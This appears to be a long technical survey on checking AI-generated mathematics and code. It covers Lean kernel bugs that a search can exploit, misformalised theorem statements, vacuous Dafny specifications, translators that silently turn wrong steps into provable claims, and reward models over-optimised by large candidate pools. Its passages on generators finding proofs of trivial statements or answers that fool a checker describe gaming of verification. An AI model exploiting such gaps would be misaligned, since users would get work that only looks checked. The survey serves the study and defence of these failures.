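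### Does a second kernel help?

Two days after the Collatz report, *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) argued that independent checking has achieved little. Paulson knew of no case in which a separate checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed, and in the Collatz case the separate checker, nanoda, failed too. Paulson saw storing proof objects for a second checker as a constant burden that hadn't helped when the kernel failed, and preferred a smaller kernel. HOL Light, another proof assistant, starts from a few basic rules and derives features such as recursive functions outside the kernel. This takes a lot of tedious work, but a mistake there can't produce a contradiction.

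In a postmortem published on 1 August, de Moura doesn't mention Paulson but makes an argument that answers his point. Fooling both checkers took a different bug in each, so independent checking still works if users keep both up to date. Nanoda also caught all the other mistakes that Selsam's search found in the official kernel. Those mistakes came from a deliberate search, so Paulson's remark about the historical record may still hold. But a deliberate search is a much better model of a generator with thousands of tries than the record of human mathematicians is.

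Paulson's case for small kernels is harder to answer. The Collatz bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, which Carneiro lists among the additions to Lean 4. Carneiro's project to verify lean4lean had uncovered an earlier soundness bug, but by July its consistency proof still didn't cover inductive types.

A second kernel also gives less protection against search than against accidents. If two kernels each accept one wrong proof in a million for unrelated reasons, both accept only one in a trillion. But a generator that searches can find a bug in each kernel and then a proof that exploits both, which may take far fewer than a trillion attempts. Adding lean4lean wouldn't have helped in July, because it contained a copy of the faulty code.

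The largest test of these methods so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis with 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem's statement exactly matched Mathlib's, which experts had vetted. Several kernels, including con-leche and con-ron, had also accepted an exported copy of the proof that contained no runnable code.

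Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the first day's checks. The proof used only the three standard axioms. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads, and a new version of con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they didn't support one of the definitions in the proof. An automated selector has to treat this outcome separately, because counting it as a rejection would have discarded a correct proof, and ignoring it would have meant losing the protection of the verified kernels.

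Not every AI-written proof gets this much attention. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. In November, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warned that in many cases nobody had yet run the recommended checks systematically. Large proofs also take a lot of computing resources to check. The post's author ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

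A system with a large pool of candidates can use the official kernel to find proofs that pass, and run the other kernels only on the proof it is about to submit. If another kernel rejects that proof, the generator may have found a bug, and the other accepted proofs in the pool need to be checked with the other kernels too.

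## When does a checked proof prove the wrong statement?

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n if n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right at first glance. With small changes in notation, it is:

```lean
import Mathlib
def Fermat : Prop := ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers, written ℕ, include zero. If a, b and c are all zero and n is 3, the two sides are equal, so the statement is false. Lean compiles it anyway, because a false statement can still be well formed.

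Mathematicians call this a misformalisation, a formal statement that doesn't mean the same thing as the original question. This one can't cause a selection system to accept a wrong answer, because the kernel will reject every attempt to prove it. A misformalisation is harmful when the formal statement is true and easier to prove than the intended one, because the kernel then accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement.

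### Six ways to misstate a theorem

The table applies six common errors to Fermat's Last Theorem.

| Error | Changed version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped hypothesis | a, b and c may be zero | False |
| Added hypothesis | a and b are equal | True and easy, since a solution would make the nth root of 2 a fraction |
| Swapped quantifier | The equation fails for some n ≥ 3, not for every n | True and easy, since it always fails once n is large enough |
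| Wrong domain | a, b and c are positive real numbers | False, since 1 + 1 is the cube of the cube root of 2 |
| Faulty local definition | The file defines its own power function, which always returns 1 | True and trivial, since 1 + 1 is not 1 |
| Vacuous claim | n is at least 3 and also less than 3 | True and trivial, since no such n exists |

Real cases are harder to spot. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public library, started by Google DeepMind, of mathematical problems stated in Lean. One file defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one whose coefficients are all odd. But in Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients of powers above its degree are zero, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials was automatically true.

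The order of two quantifiers can matter as much as their type. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, recall an example from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. The example is a bound of π/√18 + c/r on the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r. The intended theorem needs a single constant c for all packings, but the formal proof allowed a different c for each one. The project was neither rushed nor careless, and the kernel accepted the proof because it was valid for this weaker statement.

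### Why selection favours the easier theorem

Suppose a generator writes both a formal statement and a proof for each candidate. Of its statements, 90% translate the question faithfully, 5% are false, and 5% are trivially true. If it can prove the intended theorem on half its tries, 90% of the accepted candidates prove the right theorem. If it succeeds only once in a thousand tries, that share drops to about 2%, because nearly all the accepted proofs are of the trivial statements. The precision ceiling falls even though the translations are equally accurate in both cases and the kernel makes no mistakes.

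If someone writes the statement before the search begins, as comparator requires, candidates can't compete by proving different statements. But if that statement is easier than what was intended, every accepted proof in the pool fails to prove the intended theorem.

Formal statements that are easier than the original problems can inflate benchmark scores. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked all 488 problems in miniF2F by hand and corrected more than 300 formal statements. They found 16 that were impossible to prove and many that were much simpler than the original competition problem. On 36 of the most simplified problems, the prover Goedel-V2 solved 86% of the old versions but only 53% of the corrected ones. The impossible statements had instead lowered its score, since it proved 8 of 13 such problems once they were repaired. A benchmark score doesn't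 reveal either kind of error, but a system that searches for accepted proofs will submit only proofs of statements that are too easy, not of impossible ones.

A translator can also turn a wrong answer into a provable claim. Some systems formalise each candidate answer and submit one that Lean can prove. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether translators preserve mistakes. They took steps from mathematical solutions that people had marked as valid, made them invalid, and had eight models translate both versions into Lean. One altered step drew a wrong conclusion from 3^x = 5, where x was a real number. The Kimina translator made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies that equation, so any conclusion followed, including the wrong one. When Kimina translated the valid version, it made x a real number.

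All four translators trained specially for Lean often made such silent corrections, and those that were best at translating valid steps made the most. The four general-purpose models made them much less often. A likely reason is that specialised translators learn mainly from true theorems, so they have learned to produce provable statements.

Compiler feedback creates a milder version of the same pressure. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. Without tools, 54 translations compiled and two language-model judges accepted 45. When the model could see Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but it raised the number that compiled and failed the judging from 9 to 76.

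### How often are formal statements wrong?

*Formal Conjectures* gives the most detailed breakdown. The library held 7,559 statements, and its contributors had fixed 291 misformalisations. In 252 of them, the original text was clear and the translator made the mistake. Most of these involved a missing hypothesis, a wrong quantifier or a misunderstanding of Lean's conventions. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. In another 23, the text relied on an unstated convention. One problem by the mathematician Ben Green, for instance, was implicitly about sufficiently large numbers. The remaining 16 came from errors in the source.

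These counts cover only errors that somebody found. An audit of 100 statements from an early version of the library, none of them open problems, found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the original, four were unprovable and three were weaker than intended. Having 3% of statements weakened hardly affects a benchmark on which provers solve half the problems, but among open problems that provers almost never solve, the same share could account for most of the apparent successes.

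The library's maintainers use this to find errors. They regularly have AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, try to both prove and disprove the statements. When it succeeds at either, they reread the statement and usually find a misformalisation, which they correct before putting the statement back in the pool. Contributors also prove small test cases for new definitions. A test that some ordinary polynomial has odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition.

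Estimates from language-model judges are less reliable. Ospanov and colleagues examined Herald, a translator from English into Lean whose developers had reported 97% accuracy on miniF2F. To get that figure, one model translated the Lean back into English and another compared the result with the original. With 128 attempts per problem, this method rated Herald correct on 97.5% of the test problems, while people who knew Lean accepted 62.7%. With one attempt, the judge accepted 49.6% and people accepted 55.3%. The comparison isn't quite even, because people read only the first translation that compiled. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that the judge makes more errors when it has more attempts to grade. A simpler explanation is that a problem counts as correct even if the judge wrongly accepts just one of the 128 attempts.

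Judges can also be too strict. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a full version of the GPT-5.2 agent with search and drafting tools produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the textbook statements, and the two judges accepted translations for 57.7% of the statements. Three human reviewers then read all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected. A majority of the reviewers confirmed 54 of the rejections but did not confirm the other 13. The confirmed rejections account for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between compiling and acceptance.

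For newer models, a rejection was much weaker evidence of a translation error. GPT-5.2 was the only judge of translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and it accepted 83% of each model's statements. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 rejections and classified only 4 as translation errors. In nine cases GPT-5.2 gave different grades to two translations that Lean proved equivalent, and it once gave nearly identical translations a 10 and a 2. Opus was reviewing some of its own translations, and the review misses about one error in six, but even allowing for both, most of the rejections look like mistakes by GPT-5.2.

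This follows from the arithmetic of rare errors. If a share e of the compiling translations is wrong, and the judge accepts a share m of the wrong ones and rejects a share f of the faithful ones, the share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 30% of translations are wrong, 79% of its rejections are real errors, but if only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8%. The judge's rejection rate can therefore be a fair estimate of the error rate at first, then greatly overestimate it after the translator improves.

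### Which theorems did OpenAI's files prove?

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a Lean proof. Kallel and El Louadi measured the proofs at 20.6 MB and the statements, which OpenAI had put in separate files, at 55.6 KB. A reader who trusts the kernel can therefore skip the proofs, which make up 99.7% of the material.

The remaining 0.3% is hard to read because it contains 218 local definitions. Many experts have already read Mathlib's definitions of standard concepts, but readers also have to check any definitions made in the file itself. The statement about the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, has 40 local definitions, including those of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. According to the release's metadata, AI agents reviewed the files, though people may have read them too.

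Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, but often they don't. A Xena post points out that a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and its statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The post's writer hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

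The post argues that the proof itself is the best evidence that those definitions are correct, because if one of them described the wrong group, a real simple group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. The proof is good evidence against errors that leave a group out, but no evidence against a definition so loose that it lets in groups that don't belong, since a longer list only makes the theorem easier to prove.

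A Lean file can compile without stating the paper's main theorem. This was true of about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything. An automated selector that checked only whether the file compiled would have counted all of them as verified.

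OpenAI's latest release also claims more than Lean checked. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that at least one space has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The accompanying papers, dated 4 December, also claim that there are infinitely many, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that claim, so readers have to rely on the papers for it.

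### The Connes dispute

The most disputed of the ten August results is a counterexample to a conjecture that Alain Connes proposed around 1980. Mathematicians can build a larger object, called a von Neumann algebra, from any group, and very different groups can produce the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this can't happen for groups that are ICC and have property (T). A group is ICC if it is infinite and every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. Property (T) is a kind of rigidity. OpenAI's theorem is that two different groups meet both conditions and have the same algebra.

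Within a day, J. L. Nielsen published a critique arguing that one of the two groups met neither condition. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！* (梦晨, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reported three possible explanations: the Lean definition of property (T) might be wrong, the proof might cover only part of the group, or the group in the code might differ from the one in OpenAI's written description.

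The conjecture could still be true only if a definition were wrong. The kernel doesn't accept a proof about part of a group as a proof about the whole group. The code and the description could concern different groups without affecting the result, because the theorem requires only that two suitable groups exist. Kallel and El Louadi confirm that the formal statement includes ICC as an explicit condition and defines it in the standard way.

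The Lean definition of property (T) considers only Hilbert spaces from the same level of Lean's type hierarchy as the group, whereas the usual definition has no such limit. The difference looks harmless, since for a countable group it is enough to consider separable Hilbert spaces, and all of those have copies at the lowest level. But a reader needs to know both the mathematics and Lean to see that.

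Nielsen also formalised the objections in Lean, and the code compiled. This doesn't invalidate OpenAI's proof, because two theorems that Lean accepts can't contradict each other unless Lean itself has failed. Nielsen's must therefore concern different groups or definitions.

By late August, a mathematician at OpenAI had publicly rebutted the critique, others had pointed out an apparent error in its group theory, and different laboratories had circulated at least three independent machine-generated counterexamples. *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (2026) states that OpenAI's construction gives infinitely many such groups with the same algebra. The critique persisted, and in mid-September theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted an abstract that still called the conjecture open. The evidence strongly favours the counterexample. Even so, four weeks after the 223-line statement was released,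 Kallel and El Louadi could find no specialist who had publicly explained it, although they say the right person could read it in an afternoon.

### A correct theorem with a different proof

The dispute about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result concerns the proof, not the theorem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI proved that it can when a suitable force acts on the fluid, which establishes two of the four alternatives in the official problem. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the Lean proof used the library's existing statement with only technical changes, so people with no stake in the proof had written the statement before OpenAI proved it.

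Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the Lean code with OpenAI's written paper and found that the arguments differ. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than the result has, while the closest Lean version is weaker because it needs five more. The Lean code also proves a different bound on the effect of pressure, by a different method.

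They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but they point out that Lean hasn't checked the written proof. They make no claim about whether the written proof is right. In a simple demonstration, they gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it produced a correct proof with the right factors. Someone who knew only that the Lean file compiled might think the original argument was sound.

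*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) explains why Lean's kernel can't detect when a formal proof uses a different argument from the written one. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so the kernel accepts any valid proof. The difference doesn't matter to a user who wants only the theorem. But if a system generates a paper and a Lean file together and selects candidates by whether the kernel accepts the Lean file, the user may receive a verified theorem with an explanation that nobody has checked.

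### Verified programs with little to verify

Proof checkers can also verify software. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the author writes a postcondition, a claim about the result, after the word `ensures`. The verifier then tries to prove that the program always satisfies it. This example is supposed to find the largest number in a list:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) { r >= 0 }

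method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)
{
  r := 0;
}
```

The program always returns 0. The verifier accepts it because the specification `MaxCorrect` requires only that the result isn't negative. If the author left out the `ensures` line, the verifier would still accept the program but prove even less about it.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They rebuilt an earlier system for writing verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7, and generated ten programs for each HumanEval task. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a named specification. For most of the programs, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but nothing about whether they return the right answer. The files included the task's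 examples, but Dafny assumed them instead of proving them.

Vempaty and colleagues warn against treating the other 98.1% as meaningless, because a program can state a useful postcondition directly, such as `ensures r == 2 * x`, without naming a specification, and a named specification can be as empty as the one above. The 94.7% matters more, since those programs have no stated result for the verifier to prove. Most of the code was still right, passing HumanEval's own tests 92.6% of the time and the extended tests 77.4% of the time. But a verifier that accepts nearly every program is almost no help to a system that has to choose among them.

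The researchers' own system requires every component to have a postcondition that refers to a named specification. They used it to write programs in Rust for two benchmarks. Of the programs it fully verified, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on the other. Weak specifications are an obvious possible cause, but errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests themselves could also explain the failures, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

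A specification can be poor even when the program passes. The VeriContest benchmark checks for this by turning the postcondition into a small program and running it on sample outputs, to see whether it accepts the correct ones and rejects the wrong ones. For `MaxCorrect`, the list 5, 3, 7 with the wrong answer 0 would expose the problem. Of 1,316 programs that were verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 met all the benchmark's requirements, including this check on the postcondition.

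### Can a computer check the statement?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that a computer can't, even in principle, prove that a formal statement matches a question in ordinary language. It would need a formal version of the question to compare the statement with, and someone would then have to establish that this version matches the question, which is the original problem again. The regress ends only when somebody judges that a formal statement has the intended meaning. Bastounis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from computability theory. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is in general harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve for every program.

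Both arguments show that no method is guaranteed to be right, but they don't show that a language model must be worse at this than a mathematician, who can also make mistakes. In one audit by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of human reviewers agreed on only 76% to 91% of translations. In another, Lean confirmed two errors that most of the reviewers had missed. The practical question is therefore how many errors each method catches.

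Back-translation, the method Herald's developers used, uses the fewest resources. *Beyond the Library* (2026) first removes all comments from the Lean code, because they describe what the generator meant to write and could mislead the judge. *AIProver* (2026) matches each clause of the question to part of the formal statement, then looks for anything in the formal statement that the question doesn't mention. This second check can catch an added hypothesis, which a reader who checks only for omissions would miss. All these methods still depend on a model's judgement, which can be far from a human reading, as with Herald's 97.5% figure.

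Testing a formal statement gives firmer evidence of an error. If a question has only one answer and Lean can prove two, the statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem in which some children share 12 candies and get 4 each. The formal version required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean could prove both 3 and 6. This test flagged 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol translated and at least 6.1% of the statements from weaker translators. It never flags a faithful statement if the answer is unique, but it misses any error that makes a wrong answer the only provable one.

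In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) test a statement by checking what follows from it and what implies it. They have a model predict these relations from the original wording, then use Lean to try to confirm them. On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of statements, their method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful ones, compared with 63.3% for a language-model judge, and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. If it did equally well in the earlier example, where the generator proved the intended theorem once in a thousand tries, the share of accepted candidates that proved the right theorem would rise from about 2% to 14%, and the rest would still be proofs of trivial statements.

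The third option is to prove that a new statement is equivalent to one that an expert has already approved. However, any two proved theorems are logically equivalent, since each is true whether or not one assumes the other. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a method that limits the search and requires each proof to make real use of the statement it starts from. It established equivalence for 113 of 183 pairs of translations that the judges had accepted, and the other 70 remained undecided. For a pool of candidates with different formal statements, such a method could save much of the work, because an expert would read only one statement from each group of equivalent ones, along with any the method couldn't place.

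## What do reward models reward besides correctness?

For many tasks, such as summarizing a text fairly or explaining an idea clearly, nobody can write a test suite or a formal statement to check the answer. A reward model can score these answers because it learns from examples of better and worse ones. But it learns whatever separates the two groups, which usually includes more than correctness.

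### Learning from comparisons and from labels

Most reward models learn from pairs. A person, a program or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. The standard way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If two answers score r1 and r2, the first wins with probability

sigmoid(r1 − r2) = 1/(1 + e^(r2 − r1)).

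Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training makes the recorded choices as likely as possible under this formula (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*). It does this by reducing the average of log(1 + e^(r2 − r1)), where r1 is now the chosen answer's score and r2 is the rejected answer's. A pair that the network ranks correctly by 1 point adds 0.31 to the total, and one it ranks wrongly by 1 point adds 1.31.

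The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt would change nothing. Training therefore determines how answers to the same prompt compare, but a score of 2 can mean different things for different prompts.

Reward models can instead be trained on correctness labels. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) did this with GSM8K, a dataset they introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They had a GPT-3 model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the probability that a solution was correct. A solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning was therefore labelled correct.

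Using this second model to choose the best of 100 solutions raised accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. It didn't help when there were too few training problems. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because the model memorised the answers to those problems before it learned to recognise sound reasoning.

### How length and style get into the score

Suppose raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one of the same length 80% of the time, and choose the longer of two equally correct answers 60% of the time when it has 100 more words. If a Bradley–Terry model fits both figures and its score rises linearly with length, it gives 1.39 points for being correct (the natural logarithm of 80/20) and 0.41 points for every extra 100 words (the natural logarithm of 60/40). A wrong answer that is 400 words longer than a correct one then scores 0.24 points higher.

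When two answers differ in length by only a hundred words or so, as they ordinarily do, correctness decides which one the reward model ranks higher. In a pool of a thousand candidates, some wrong answer is likely to be unusually long, and its length can raise its score above those of correct answers. The training data may contain hardly any pairs with such a large difference in length, so there may be no evidence that raters would prefer the longer answer.

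Headings, a confident tone or familiar phrasing can affect the score in the same way. Raters may just like them, but they may also be signs of correctness, because people who lay out their work neatly tend to make fewer mistakes. A network that can't follow the reasoning can still use such signs, and on average they help. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small checker with a large generator did much better than a large checker with a small generator, and suggested that the checker may often rely on fairly coarse signs of quality.

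Gui and colleagues found that one reward model could rank answers almost as well without the question as with it. On the same MATH-500 answers, a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model ranked correct answers above wrong ones 81% of the time with the right question, 79% with the question masked, and 64% with a question from another problem. The drop with the wrong question shows that the model does use a question when it has one. For a Tulu reward model, the corresponding figures were 74%, 70% and 61%.

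This doesn't prove that either model judges by style, because a worked solution usually repeats most of the problem, and a reader can spot an arithmetic slip without seeing the question. But a checker that can't see the question can't tell when a solution has misread it. Masking the question lowered the Skywork model's accuracy on this benchmark by only two points, so catching misread questions can't contribute much to that accuracy.

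*RewardBench 2* includes a more direct test of preferences unrelated to correctness. One prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, which has seven right answers. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. A mild preference for "green" over "red" is harmless, but if the spread is wide, a wrong answer of the favored kind can outscore a right one. The reward model with the highest overall score, from Skywork, got 81 out of 100 on this test.

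The obvious way to correct for length is to subtract its effect from the score. In the example with the raters, subtracting 0.41 points per hundred words restores the right order because length was unrelated to correctness. If longer answers were also more complete, the same subtraction would discard useful information. Either way, it would leave every other shortcut in place.

Evidence on length corrections is thin and partly indirect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) concerns methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In its experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a length correction changed the balance between win rate and distance from the starting model, but win rates still declined under heavy optimisation, and the correction may have made the decline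 worse. A selection system might respond differently, but the result suggests that length was not the only shortcut.

### The first measurements of over-optimisation

Cobbe and colleagues also reported one of the earliest cases of accuracy falling as candidates were added. With a 6-billion-parameter checker, accuracy on GSM8K improved up to about 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall. They attributed the decline to larger searches eventually finding solutions that fool the checker. Letting several of the top-ranked solutions vote on the answer improved accuracy further. Voting helps if the solutions that fool the checker reach different answers, because each wrong answer then gets only one vote.

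Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They used it to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they selected answers using a small model and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

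The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the gain over a random answer followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, log N − (N − 1)/N, and α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that value. The team chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

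Because d grows slowly with N, the formula implies that the gain declines gradually after its peak. The table shows this for a reward model whose gain peaks at 100 candidates.

| Candidates | Gain, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|
| 10 | 86% |
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 22% |

The gain would reach zero only at about five million candidates. In the earlier example with 1% polished failures, success fell from 88% with ten candidates to 37% with a hundred. The gold score measures degrees of quality and is averaged over many prompts, so it can fall gradually even if results on some prompts fall steeply.

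Reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, because the gold score would then have kept rising.

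The experiment measured how far the small models departed from the gold model they copied, but not how far any of them departed from what people want. If the gold model overrated long answers, a small model that did the same would look accurate.

### Do newer reward models decline too?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

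They wanted to know how the best achievable gain depends on M, the number of comparisons. In a simplified model where the quality of every answer is an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ, they prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A small K limits the gain because the system has searched too little, and a small M limits it because the reward model knows too little. Once K passes the second limit, more candidates can't raise the bound. Since K is roughly log N − 1, the largest useful pool grows about in proportion to M, but the gain grows extremely slowly. Squaring the number of comparisons from 600 to 360,000 raises √(log M) by only 41%.

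The measured peaks closely fitted a straight line in √(log M), although a line in log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. The simplified model also leaves out generalisation, since each comparison in it gives information only about the two answers compared, while a real reward model learns general patterns. The fits use the best pool size for each reward model, so they would be the same whether quality fell or levelled off beyond that size.

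The best recent evidence of actual declines comes from Gui and colleagues. They found that choosing the top-scored candidate was harmful in only six of 65 combinations of reward model and task. All six were on MBPP+, and the reward models involved were not all small. With Nemotron-340B, which has 340 billion parameters, submitting the highest-scored of 32 programs was 7.6 points worse than submitting one at random.

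*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that accuracy levels off or falls beyond roughly 64 to 256 candidates. The measurements don't support one range for all reward models. Success with Nemotron-340B on MBPP+ started falling at the second candidate, while Cobbe and colleagues saw gains up to 400 candidates. Gui and colleagues tested four reward models on mathematics, and none showed a clear decline by 256 candidates when given the question.

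### Does a high benchmark score mean better selection?

Developers usually choose a reward model from a public ranking. One such ranking, *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model has to pick the one acceptable answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

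To test whether these scores predict how well a reward model selects answers, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers per prompt on seven other benchmarks. A model's *RewardBench 2* score correlated with its average result at 0.87, though the correlation was weaker for some tasks, including following precise instructions and recalling obscure facts. The base model mattered a great deal in mathematics, where reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on Llama models ten times as large.

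A correlation of 0.87 is useful for avoiding bad reward models, but less so for choosing between two good ones, because the 113 models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Results with 16 candidates are also weak evidence about a pool of a thousand, as the theory of ROC curves showed.

Other benchmarks give similar but uneven results. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores produced larger best-of-N gains in code and mathematics. *Cheems* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese, compared 26 reward models that each chose among 32 answers. Its human-labelled comparisons predicted the results much better than the original RewardBench, and better than versions of the same benchmark labelled by GPT-4o. A good general ranking may therefore not be enough for a new language or subject.

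Ordinary ranking accuracy works better as a warning if developers measure it on their own task. Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each combination in half, used one half to decide whether to limit the pool size, and tested the limit on the other. The limit clearly helped in nine of 130 tests. Given one case where the limit helped and one where it didn't, their measure of how often top-scoring answers are correct ranked the first higher 98% of the time. Ordinary accuracy on the same candidates did so 97% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. In this data, the reward models that failed among the top-scoring answers were mostly poor throughout, although in theory ordinary accuracy can miss a defect confined to the top scores.

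### A new generator needs a new threshold

A fixed score threshold can let through more wrong answers when a larger generator replaces a smaller one. In Iyengar's test of 19 reward models, resetting the threshold for each generator removed this effect.

This happened because all of the larger model's answers scored higher, whether right or wrong. Suppose a threshold of 2 accepts 90% of the old generator's correct answers, and every score rises by 1 with the new generator. Far more wrong answers now pass, but raising the threshold to 3 restores the old error rates exactly. Such shifts are unsurprising because Bradley–Terry training never gives a score an absolute meaning.

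Resetting the threshold requires some labelled answers from the new generator. Picking the top-scoring answer from a single generator needs no adjustment, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order. Scores do need adjusting when the pool mixes two generators, because if one generator's answers all score a point higher for being more polished, its wrong answers can beat the other's correct ones.

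### Scoring each step

The reward models discussed so far, called outcome reward models, give one score to a finished answer. A process reward model scores every step of a solution. Cobbe and colleagues built a checker that falls between the two. It predicted after every token (a word or part of a word) whether the solution would end in the right answer, but it was trained only on whether the final answer was right. It learned more slowly than a version that made one prediction at the end, but it eventually did better and was less prone to memorising.

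To rank candidates, a system must combine each candidate's step scores into one number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes choosing the solution whose lowest step score is highest, because one bad step can ruin a solution. If one candidate's steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and another's all score 0.7, the averages are equal, but this rule picks the second. The rule has its own length bias, towards short answers. If the model gives a sound step a badly low score 2% of the time, at random, a sound solution of 10 steps has an 18% chance of at least one such score, and one of 50 steps has a 64% chance.

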